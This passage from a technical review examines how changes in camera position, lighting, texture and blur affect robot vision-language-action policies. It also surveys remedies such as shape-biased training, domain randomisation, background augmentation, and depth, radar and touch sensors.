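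The team also tested two of the transformers on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. The direction of the light and the position of the screwdriver differed from those in the demonstrations. The network with the higher Jaccard index succeeded in four of ten attempts. The other, trained partly on videos of people handling objects, never grasped the screwdriver and usually failed to locate it. This agrees with the simulations but adds little evidence, because the team tested only two networks, with ten attempts each.

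### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

Later studies tested complete vision-language-action models and dropped the comparison with shape bias. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modifies LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which an arm moves household objects according to a written instruction. It makes seven kinds of change: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the object layout, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the texture of the table and surroundings, and image noise or blur.

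The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the ten models. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, π0-FAST is a variant of π0, and OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA. The last row gives the average loss over all ten models.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background texture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
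| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| Average loss in points | – | 62 | 60 | 30 | 23 | 40 |

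Of the seven changes, moving the camera hurt performance the most on average, and new background textures hurt it the least. A preference for shape wouldn't obviously help with a moved camera, because the object now appears in a different part of the image. Even if the network recognises the object perfectly, the link it learned between image position and arm movement is no longer correct.

Three models are clear exceptions to the average. WorldVLA lost 64.6 points when background textures changed, more than it lost when the lighting or starting pose changed. OpenVLA lost 51.2 and Nora 37.4. All three models see the scene only through an outside camera, which captures a lot of background. That can't be the whole reason, because the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost only 2.8 points.

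The wrist camera helped more when the lighting changed. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell 11 points under new lighting with the wrist camera and 27 without it. Fei and colleagues explain that the wrist camera's close-up view changes less when the room's lighting does. When they blacked out only the outside view, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, but success fell to almost zero when they blacked out the wrist view too.

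The small drop in success on new backgrounds may also make the models seem better at recognising objects than they are, because a policy that mostly repeats a familiar reach can cope with a new background without recognising much. When the team added confusing objects to the scene, five of the ten models did only slightly worse. When they moved the target object, success dropped sharply, which suggests that the models had learned where the object usually lies. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task.

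### Changing the scene in the middle of a task

In LIBERO-Plus, the scene is already different when the robot starts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, changed it while the arm was reaching. They ran each of 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of trials, and both trials in a pair shared the same history:

1. The policy attempts the task with no added change, and the program records every movement.
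2. The program restores the starting scene and replays those movements exactly, until the gripper first comes close to the object.
3. It makes one change, and the policy carries on from there.

If Y⁰ is 1 when the policy completes the unchanged trial and 0 when it doesn't, and Y¹ is the same for the changed trial, the average effect over N pairs is

Δ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (Yᵢ¹ − Yᵢ⁰)

Every policy's success rate fell, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points overall. Geometry changes, in which the target or its destination moved, lowered it by 21.2 to 52.4 points, while changes in appearance and clutter lowered it by 1.2 to 16.2 points. The table shows the eight changes separately, with 1,000 pairs per policy for each.

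| Change | Median loss in points | Range across 14 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Target moves | 40.7 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Camera shifts | 29.4 | Gain of 0.9 to loss of 55.9 |
| Image noise, with part of the view covered | 27.0 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
| Destination moves | 24.8 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Five distracting objects appear | 12.7 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| Obstacle appears | 4.4 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Colours of the image change | 2.6 | 0 to 24.4 |
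| Light changes | 0.6 | Gain of 0.7 to loss of 7.6 |

For most policies, the distracting objects account for most of the loss from appearance and clutter. The colour change shifts the colours of the whole picture without giving any object a new surface, so it is weak evidence of how a policy would handle a repainted object. One policy, DiT4DiT, still lost 24.4 points when the colours changed.

The light and colour changes also came late. By then the gripper was close to the object, so the policy had already found it under familiar conditions. For three policies, the team tested the effect of timing by also shifting the camera before the task began. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of trials with the usual view, 12.4% when the camera shifted midway and 1.3% when it shifted before the start. The other two policies lost about four points more with the early shift than with the late one. New light or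 colours might likewise do more harm than the table suggests if they were present from the start.

Image noise was among the most damaging changes in both benchmarks. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar for blur in a simulated household. They tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, on four long tasks such as washing lettuce. The mildest blur lowered its performance by 18.8 points, as much as turning the outside camera by up to six degrees. Of the attempts that failed only because of the change, 36% failed in the first stage of the task under blur, compared with 19% with the turned camera.

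This large loss from slight blur fits the weaker version of premise 1, that networks depend on local detail, although that version was about CNNs. The result comes from a single policy, because the other two the team considered rarely completed the tasks even without visual changes.

### Why paired trials matter

Robot trials vary a lot in difficulty, since an object may lie within easy reach in one and behind a bottle in the next. When the changed and unchanged trials come from separate sets, some of the measured difference may come from the scenes. Pairing removes that source of error, and it also shows which individual trials the change affected. For MolmoAct2, the policy with the highest success rate after a change, the 8,000 pairs divide like this:

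| | Succeeds after the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the change | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Fails without the change | 264 | 1,309 |

The success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, a loss of 13.4 percentage points. The policy failed in 1,336 (21%) of the 6,427 trials it had completed before, and succeeded in 264 that it had failed before. Pairing the trials reduced the standard error of the loss from about 0.69 points to about 0.48. Separate sets would have needed roughly twice as many trials for the same precision.

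An average change near zero can hide real effects. When the camera shifted midway, HiMem-WAM's success rate barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%, but it failed 66 trials that it had completed before and completed 67 that it had failed. Wang and colleagues report a camera change that caused no net loss, although the outcome changed in 8 of 80 paired trials.

A policy can also lose few points because its success rate was low to begin with. SmolVLA lost 11.0 points, the fewest of the 14 policies, but it completed only 26% of the unchanged trials and failed in more than half of those when the visuals changed.

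Nobody can pair trials this exactly on a real robot, because a person has to put the objects back by hand and the arm never moves exactly the same way twice. In an experiment described below, an operator accidentally ran the same policy twice within ten minutes, in similar light and with the same ten ball positions. The policy succeeded at seven positions in each run, but the two runs had the same outcome at only six of the ten, about what chance would produce.

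### New surfaces on real robots

Simulated surfaces and cameras differ from real ones, so the ranking of changes could be an artefact of the simulator. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by using a simulator with realistic images to test policies trained only on recordings of real robots. They varied the scene in two easy tasks, putting either a banana or a banana and a cube into a bowl. The table gives success rates in percent.

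| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Strong shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Overexposure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| Outside camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Yang and colleagues describe the models as robust to light, which fits π0.5 but not π0. π0 succeeded 70% of the time in dim light, so it can do the tasks, but it failed every time under strong shadows or overexposure. For all three policies, moving the wrist camera hurt performance more than moving the outside camera. LIBERO-Plus couldn't have shown this because Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera.

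The easy tasks also make π0.5 look better than it is, because it completed just 28% of the full benchmark's 120 tasks. Four policies ranked in the same order on the full benchmark as in trials on real robots. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so the match is encouraging but not conclusive.

On real robots, *ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that the changes ranked from most to least harmful in much the same order as in the simulations. The researchers trained π0.5 on 30 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, and it succeeded in 32.7% of trials in the original setting. Success fell to 5.7% when the arm started in a different pose, to 13.3% when the camera was moved and to 16.7% when the object was moved. It fell less with a new table texture (to 25.7%) or new lighting (to 26.3%).

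Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) report contrary results in *Mask World Model*. They trained three policies on 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf or pouring water into a bowl, and ran them on a real robot arm. They then switched to a tablecloth with an unfamiliar pattern, made the light brighter or dimmer, or swapped the objects for ones of the same shape and size in new colours. The table shows success rates in percent, each from 80 trials.

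| Policy | Familiar conditions | New tablecloth | New light | New object colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-ACT | 23.8 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| π0 | 38.8 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 26.3 |
| Mask World Model | 67.5 | 27.5 | 56.3 | 42.5 |

The new tablecloth lowered success rates the most for all three models. π0 kept only 36% of its original success rate, whereas in LIBERO-Plus it kept 83% under new background textures. The tablecloth's bold pattern surrounds every object on the table, which may make it harder to handle than the new textures in the simulation.

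The Mask World Model comes close to a test of shape-based vision. GE-ACT learned to predict the next frames of a video, including their textures. The Mask World Model first learned to predict masks, which are flat-coloured silhouettes of the arm and the objects, so this stage trained it on outlines and positions but not surface appearance. The Mask World Model had the highest success rate in every condition.

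But it was also much better under familiar conditions, so its lead in the changed scenes is only partly due to robustness. Averaged over the three changes, it kept 62% of its original success rate, compared with 53% for GE-ACT and 49% for π0. With the new object colours, it kept 63%, the same share as GE-ACT, whereas a policy that relied only on outlines should have kept all of its original success rate.

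One possible reason is the second stage of training, when the team dropped the masks and trained the whole network to match the demonstrated movements. The demonstrations always showed the same tablecloth and object colours, so surface appearance was again a reliable cue. Park and colleagues found that further training on such images removed most of a CNN's earlier insensitivity to texture.

Few of these experiments change the surface of the object the robot handles, but *TACT* (2025) reports one that did. A humanoid robot learned to handle a box with a sponge-like surface, and the researchers then gave the box a yellow and red checked pattern. The policies that used vision failed, while one that relied on touch alone did as well as before. The box kept its shape, so this looks like the failure that premise 2 describes. However, the policy that used vision without touch also failed completely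 on boxes with the original surface but a different size. It seems to have learned what one particular box looks like, and a preference for shape might not have prevented this.

### When the camera cancels the change

A change in the room doesn't always show up in the policy's input. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations of a low-cost arm putting a green ball into a basket. Each policy was tested ten times in normal light (about 520 lux) and ten times in low light (about 45 lux). The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

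Cowling thinks the most likely reason so little changed is that both cameras had automatic exposure, which collects light for longer when a scene is dim. The light reaching the cameras fell about tenfold, but the average brightness of the recorded images fell by only 3% for the front camera and 19% for the wrist camera. He didn't repeat the trials with the exposure locked to confirm the cause. He found no sign that the longer exposure had added motion blur.

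The experiment is too small to rule out a ten-point loss in success, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 19. The policies also never received dark images, so the experiment doesn't show whether they can cope with them, or how CNNs respond to darkness, even though two of the four policies use a small ResNet.

Simulators usually alter the image that the policy receives, with no camera to correct for the change. The average 30-point loss from new lighting in LIBERO-Plus therefore probably overstates how much an evenly dimmer room would hurt a robot with automatic exposure. A robot maker may gain more from checking the camera's settings than from changing the network.

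Automatic exposure adjusts the whole picture at once, so it doesn't remove hard shadows or glare, and Cowling tested neither. It can also compensate only so far in near darkness. When Lou and colleagues changed the brightness, π0's success rate fell by more than half, while the other two policies' rates fell by only about a fifth. Different exposure settings could explain part of why these results differ from Cowling's.

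### Comparing changes of different kinds

The rankings depend on how large the researchers made each change. There is no common unit for comparing a ten-centimetre camera shift with a table's change from wood to marble. Wang and colleagues warn that equal severity levels in their benchmark don't mean equally large changes across factors. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues reduced their camera shift to a quarter of its size and applied it from the start, X-VLA's success rate rose from 1.3% to 36.0%.

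Jiang and colleagues, who worked with classifiers, matched their visual changes by how much damage each one did. None of the robot teams did this, so their results are more useful for finding out what a particular robot can't handle than for deciding whether geometry or texture matters more in general.

A developer can avoid this problem by measuring how much each factor varies where the robot will work and testing over that range. In a factory, for example, a camera bolted to a robot arm may shift by a few millimetres in a year, while new packaging arrives every week. The texture results would matter more there than the camera results, even though the benchmarks rank them the other way round.

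The choice of policies also limits the results. π0, π0.5, OpenVLA and SmolVLA all use vision transformers, not CNNs. If CNNs depend more on local texture, a new tablecloth might hurt them more than it hurt most models in LIBERO-Plus. Only Burns and colleagues compared a range of CNNs and transformers under new textures. In two of their three matched pairs, the transformer did much better than the ResNet in changed scenes, and in the third the two were about equal.

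### A cue-conflict test for robots

None of these experiments tests shape against texture in a robot's own task. Researchers, including Kim and colleagues, have given the cue-conflict test to many image classifiers, but a search of papers from 2025 onwards found no such test on a robot policy. Burns and colleagues came closest by measuring shape bias on classifiers that shared an image network with the robot policies. A policy trained on top of that network could weight the network's features quite differently than a classifier does.

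The test would be fairly easy to build with a printer and some toy fruit. A researcher could put two objects in front of the arm, one shaped like a strawberry with the skin of a lemon and the other shaped like a lemon with the skin of a strawberry, and tell the robot to pick up the strawberry. Over many trials, the policy's shape bias would be the number of reaches towards the strawberry-shaped object divided by the number of reaches towards either object.

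LIBERO-Plus suggests two precautions. Some policies carry out a familiar task regardless of the instruction, so the researcher should first check that the policy picks the right fruit when both look normal. The researcher should also swap the two objects' positions between trials, because a policy may reach for the spot where the strawberry lay during training. Finally, the researcher should score which object the arm reaches for, not whether the arm lifts it, because a lemon and a strawberry need different grips.

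A researcher with scores for a dozen or more policies could check whether success rates fall less for the more shape-biased ones when ordinary fruit gets a new colour or pattern. The policies would need similar success rates with unaltered fruit, or the comparison would mostly reflect which ones were better to begin with.

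## Ways to make a robot's vision more robust

A developer whose robot fails on a new tablecloth or under a spotlight has four main options. Only one of them, training for shape, depends on premise 4, the claim that a stronger shape bias makes vision more robust.

| Route | How it should help | Changes it suits best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for shape | Fine texture becomes a less useful cue | Lost detail, new surfaces | Accuracy on classes that differ mainly in surface |
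| Vary the training images | Irrelevant features stop predicting the right answer | Whatever the developer varies | Choosing the variations and generating the images |
| Train larger models on broader data | More conditions appear in training | Conditions common in the data | Memory and speed on the robot |
| Add a sensor | Distance or contact doesn't depend on how a surface looks | Misleading surfaces, darkness and, with radar, fog | Hardware, calibration and conflicting signals |

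### Starting with an infant's eyesight

The strongest recent result for shape training comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They gave networks blurry, faint, grey images at first and gradually restored the detail, as happens in human sight between birth and the age of 25. They took the pace from published measurements of people's eyesight. At each stage of training, the network has an age in months, and a program alters its images in three ways:

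- **Sharpness.** The program blurs the image by σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x), where w is the image's width in pixels and x is the eyesight at that age, written as a fraction. An image 224 pixels wide gets a blur of about 9 pixels at 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.
- **Contrast.** The program splits the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes those weaker than T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1). Here P is the strength of the strongest pattern, t is the age in months and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The researchers choose β and λ, which set how strict the cut-off is at birth and how fast it relaxes.
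- **Colour.** The program mixes a greyscale copy with the original: (1 − S) · grey + S · colour, where S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63%. The diet tuned for accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The most shape-biased version reached 90%, about the same as four-year-old children.

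These networks also got better at using overall form, an ability that training on stylised images hardly improves. Lu and colleagues tested them on scenes whose elements form the outline of a hidden object. The most shape-biased version identified the hidden object in 36% of the images, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylised images.

The researchers then tested the balanced version on 16 kinds of corruption. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images of degraded quality, such as heavily compressed ones. It also needed less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training.

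This is better evidence for premise 4 than stylised training provided, because shape bias, the use of overall form, and robustness rose together. When the team applied the three changes separately, the contrast step raised shape bias to 73% and helped against most corruptions, while blur raised it to only 41% and helped mainly against blur and JPEG compression. But some of the gain probably comes from familiarity, because the diet includes blurred images and JPEG compression discards weak patterns much as the contrast step does. Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for the gains under noise and rain.

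As a control, the team trained a network on the same degradations in random order, and it developed a weaker shape bias than the network that followed the natural order. Since both networks saw the same kinds of images, comparing their accuracy under noise and fog would come close to isolating the effect of shape bias.

### Cheaper ways to encourage shape

Other methods change the network or add a term to its training objective. Their gains are smaller and less consistent.

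Many CNNs use max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, spaced out the positions each window samples so that the window covers a wider area. They kept the filters unchanged and retrained only the final classifier, so the method takes very little computation. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs but fell from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds, many of which differ more in their coats than in their outlines.

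Sawada and colleagues try to predict where the wider pooling will help by smoothing away an image's texture and measuring how similar the result is to the original. They recommend the wider pooling for image collections that score above 0.8. Four of their six collections did, but the wider pooling improved accuracy on two of those and reduced it on the other two. A developer would do better to test it on the robot's own images than to rely on the score.

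Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, added terms to the training objective. One penalises a network for responding differently to a photograph and a blurred copy:

L = L_class + λ · (average squared difference between the two responses)

One term raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by only 0.3 points, because it gained 1.9 points under blur but lost as much under noise. The other term, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes different classes apart, gained 0.8 points. The team left measuring shape bias for later work, so it isn't clear that either term taught the networks to use shape.

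*ODF-Net* builds edge detection into the network. A second pathway applies edge filters, which stay fixed during training, to a greyscale copy of the image, then spreads their output to neighbouring positions to close gaps in contours. This pathway replaces the last stage of a ResNet-18 and cuts the number of parameters by 63%, which helps on a small onboard computer. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, although the network had trained only on clean ones. Under a blur that imitates frosted glass it rose from 52% to 70%, but in fog it fell from 76% to 72%. Because the design both adds edge detection and removes a stage, the edges may not account for all of the improvement.

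A CNN can become more shape-biased without retraining. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only the strongest 10% or 20% of the responses in each feature map, which raised shape bias to the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison. When Doshi and colleagues tested this method, however, it barely improved the ability to use an object's overall form.

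### Random textures in simulation

Domain randomisation produces varied training images in a simulator by changing whatever shouldn't affect the robot's decision, such as the colour of a table. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the approach to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed completely randomising every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest.

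Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a detector entirely on simulated camera images with unrealistic random textures. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world is just one more variation to the detector. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, even with distracting objects nearby or part of the target hidden, and a robot used it to grasp objects in clutter.

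When every object gets a random texture, texture matches the class only by chance, so the training goes far beyond the one-ninth threshold in the worked example. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that Tobin and colleagues also randomised the light and the position of the camera. Varying the camera position is an advantage over stylised training, because moving the camera was among the most damaging changes in the robot experiments.

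Developers still choose the range of variation largely by trial and error. He and Xu describe a system that uses a language model to propose the ranges and matches the results of human designs, but they consider it an open question whether this is suitable for safety-critical choices. A newer alternative makes the simulator more realistic by reconstructing real scenes from images. Policies trained in one such simulator succeeded in 86% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

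### New backgrounds for recorded demonstrations

A developer who already has recordings of a real robot can vary those instead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, turned 50 demonstrations of each task into 300 by generating new backgrounds:

1. A person draws boxes around the relevant objects in one image, which takes about a minute.
2. A detector suggests objects at the start of each of the other recordings, and DINOv2 matches them to the labelled ones. A tracking program then follows their outlines through the recording.
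3. An image generator makes a new background B, and a program pastes the original robot and objects onto it: new image = M · I + (1 − M) · B. I is the original image, and M is 1 on the robot and the objects and 0 everywhere else.
4. During training, an extra term pulls together the features of the same object in different images and pushes apart those of different objects.

The main policy tested, ACT, uses a ResNet-50, so these results apply directly to CNNs. The table gives success rates in percent on real robots. The last three rows combine a changed background, changed lighting and distracting objects.

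| Test | No added images | Best rival method | RoboAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds, single arm | 21 | 40 | 68 |
| New backgrounds, two-armed robot | 17 | 39 | 70 |
| All three changes, single arm | 9 | 31 | 47 |
| All three changes, two-armed robot | 16 | 34 | 60 |
| All three changes, humanoid | 19 | 42 | 67 |

RoboAug also helped under 20 new lighting conditions, although it doesn't generate new lighting. On one task, putting corn into a pot, it succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 30% for the best rival. On two tasks with all three changes, success rose from 15% to 33% with the extra training term alone, to 55% with new backgrounds alone, and to 68% with both.

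RoboAug copies each object's pixels unchanged, so the policy can rely on the object's texture as much as before. The gains therefore don't come from a preference for shape, and much of the original weakness must have come from the background. This agrees with what Tartaglini and colleagues found when they faded the background of the cue-conflict images. Copying the pixels also means that RoboAug offers no direct protection when someone repaints the object or moves the camera.

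Generating a recording of 200 images takes about 0.2 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so 250 such recordings take 50 hours per task. The robot doesn't need the image generator or the outlines while it works.

### When training removes a useful cue

Too much variation can teach a robot to ignore something it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) showed this with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. In simulation, SmolVLA succeeded in 58% to 89% of trials under normal light, depending on the group of tasks. A spotlight with random settings cut this to between 8% and 22%, and a spotlight tuned to cause failure cut it to zero.

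The researchers then trained the model on images with strongly altered colours, brightness and sharpness. Its success rate under the tuned spotlight rose to between 47% and 93%, almost the same as in normal light. But when a real arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed, the model's success rate was at most 48.8%, compared with 78.8% without this training. A robot that always lifted a ball but chose it at random would succeed half the time.

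Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the training made the model shape-biased and almost blind to colour. The model did well on greyscale images, which supports the claim about colour. The claim about shape bias is less certain because they didn't test shape against texture. Either way, shape alone couldn't identify the right ball, because the red and blue balls had the same shape.

One remedy was to vary everything except hue, which separates red from blue. The model then chose and moved the correct ball in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The cameras used automatic exposure throughout, so automatic exposure doesn't protect a robot from a coloured spotlight, though it may help in an evenly dim room.

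### Larger models and broader data

Some of the most shape-biased networks are simply very large. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model came closer to people's balance of shape and texture than any earlier one and was more robust. *VFA* (2024) found a similar trend in the range of detail that networks use to recognise objects. People use a narrow range, in which the finest detail is about twice as fine as the coarsest. Larger networks came closer to this range, and would match it at about 31 billion parameters if the trend continued.

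That figure is an extrapolation, and size isn't the only way to get a human-like shape bias. The developmental diet came close with a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters.

Adding a language model to a vision system has no predictable effect on shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), one vision-language model, which answers questions about images, had a shape bias of 68%, but shape bias had no clear relation to the size of the language model. Changing the wording of the question can shift the model's preference for shape. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) points out that wording can only select among features that reach the language model. It also cites evidence that vision-language models are more shape-biased than their own image encoders, yet mostly miss shapes formed by the arrangement of a scene.

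Broad training hasn't made robot policies reliable under new conditions either. In the RoboAug study, the pretrained π0 succeeded in 28% of trials on two of the humanoid's tasks, and in 65% after training with RoboAug's images. Watanabe and colleagues found that their spotlight also caused severe failures in OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters.

Memory is another obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 22-billion-parameter model fill 44 gigabytes, and the original Jetson Nano has four. Even a board with enough memory has to read all the weights for each image, so at 200 gigabytes a second it can process at most four or five images a second. A vision-language-action model with three to seven billion parameters needs 6 to 14 gigabytes, which a large onboard computer can hold. A robot could also send its images to a remote server, but that adds delay, and a car at 30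 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

### Using language only during training

A small network can learn from a language model without needing that model on the robot. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with ordinary labelled photographs.

In explicit guidance, a language model turns a written description of each class into a list of numbers. During training, the image network has to make its features for two photographs about as similar as the descriptions of their classes:

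L = L_class + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_image − S_language‖²

N is the number of photographs in a batch, and each S is a table of the similarities between every pair. The developer removes the language model after training, so the robot does no extra computation. In implicit guidance, a fixed piece of the language model stays between the image network and the classifier.

Both methods made networks rely more on shape when classifying images with conflicting cues. The table shows accuracy in percent for networks trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

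| Test images | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 58.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 10.6 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Explicit guidance is an easy improvement, but the guided networks still got 85% of the artistic renditions and 97% of the difficult photographs wrong. Implicit guidance did better when the background was misleading. It raised accuracy on waterbirds shown on land from 13% to 20%, compared with 18% for explicit guidance. Gowda and colleagues tested only classification, and they leave to future work whether the benefit extends to detectors.

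### Measuring distance instead of inferring shape

A camera shows contours only where colour or brightness changes. A depth camera or a lidar measures how far away each visible point is, so it records an object's form more directly. A lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo:

distance = (speed of light · time) / 2

In a depth image, cyclists printed on the back of a van appear flat, and a repainted car keeps the same shape. Depth sensors could therefore give a robot much of the benefit described in premise 4 without any change to its network's shape bias. But they have trouble with some of the same objects as cameras do. A black parcel reflects little infrared light, and a laser pulse mostly passes through a glass door. Depth images also don't show whether a tomato is ripe.

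Fog weakens a lidar's light on the way out and again on the way back, which doubles the exponent in the earlier fog formula to give e^(−2βd). In moderately thick fog (β = 0.02 per metre), 14% of the light survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, compared with 37% for the one-way trip from the object to a camera. Fog weakens radar much less, because the droplets are far smaller than radar waves, which are millimetres long.

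Radar gives a coarse picture, however. Its beam width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A car radar with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide has a beam about two metres across at 50 metres. At that distance, it can detect an object but can't resolve a pedestrian's outline.

The main argument for combining sensors is that they fail at different times. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a radar one in 100, and each raises a false alarm in the same share of encounters without an obstacle. If their errors are independent, the result depends on when the car brakes:

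| The car brakes when | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports an obstacle | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Either sensor reports one | 0.001% | About 1.1% |
| Both sensors report one | About 1.1% | 0.001% |

The best argument for using cameras alone is also in the table: adding radar makes the car either brake unnecessarily more often or miss more obstacles, unless the software can judge which sensor is right. A car needs cameras anyway to read signs and traffic lights, and developers have far more photographs than radar recordings to train on. Each extra sensor also adds cost and needs calibration. Supporters of camera-only driving also argue that people drive by sight.

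That last argument is weakest where people can't see well either, as in the crashes in investigation EA26002. Radar might have helped in those crashes, although the public documents don't show that it would have prevented any of them. For a slow robot in a well-lit warehouse, cameras may be enough, and a depth camera is a fairly cheap addition.

### Adding touch

When a robot holds an egg, its hand often hides the egg from the camera. *TipDex-VTLA* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot whose hands have pressure sensors. The robot's policy uses the sensor readings to correct its movements when vision becomes unreliable.

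The policy first learns to predict what its hands should feel during a planned movement. The researchers then take recorded images, alter the lighting in most of them and compare the movements that the policy plans with and without the change. If D is the average squared difference between the two plans, the reliability of the image is

q = exp(−D / λ)

where λ sets how quickly the score falls. Identical plans give a score of 1. A small extra network learns to estimate the score from a single image, since a working robot has no normally lit copy to compare. When the score is low, or when the hands feel something unexpected, the policy allows touch to make larger corrections.

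The robot moved an egg, pinched a grape, pulled out a tissue and poured mung beans, with 20 trials per task in each kind of light. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Policy | Touch | Normal light | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | 55.0 | 23.8 |
| T-Rex | Yes | 71.3 | 22.5 |
| N0-VTLA | Yes | 68.8 | 31.3 |
| TipDex-VTLA | Yes | 87.5 | 73.8 |
| TipDex-VTLA without the reliability score | Yes | 85.0 | 42.5 |

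Touch sensing alone didn't make the policies robust. T-Rex has touch sensing and still did no better than π0.5 in new lighting. Most of TipDex-VTLA's advantage there came from estimating when the camera was unreliable. Touch also helps little before contact, so the robot still has to find the grape by sight.

Training a sense of touch in simulation is also hard. He and Xu note that simulators model contact poorly. They expect randomisation to work less reliably for touch than for vision, though no controlled study has tested this.

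### Changes that nobody foresaw

One objection to all four routes is that they protect a robot only against changes its designers anticipated. *ODF-Net* raises it against altering training images, since developers must predict the corruptions. It also applies to TipDex-VTLA, whose reliability score was trained on dim, strong, uneven and redirected light, and the tests used mostly similar lighting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects only changes in lighting, so a smeared lens might not lower it.

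Protection sometimes extends beyond the conditions used in training, so the objection is too strong as a general claim. RoboAug generated only backgrounds but helped under new lighting. The developmental diet contained no rain or random noise, yet it improved accuracy under both. The fixed edge filters of *ODF-Net* helped against most corruptions without any degraded training images, although they made the network worse in fog. No team could have predicted all these results from its method, so a developer can't assume that protection will carry over to conditions absent from training.

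A developer also can't solve the problem by training a network to ignore every possible change. A white ball under red light can produce the same pixels as a red ball under white light. If nothing else in the image reveals the colour of the light, no network can name the ball's colour correctly in both cases. Training a network to give the same answer under any light pushes it to stop using colour, as happened with SmolVLA. The developer has to decide which changes matter for the task, which requires some foresight.

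Adding a sensor takes less foresight of this kind. Radar designers don't have to imagine every advertisement that might appear on a tram, because the metal reflects radio waves whatever picture is on it. They do have to assume that obstacles reflect radio waves well enough, and some materials don't.

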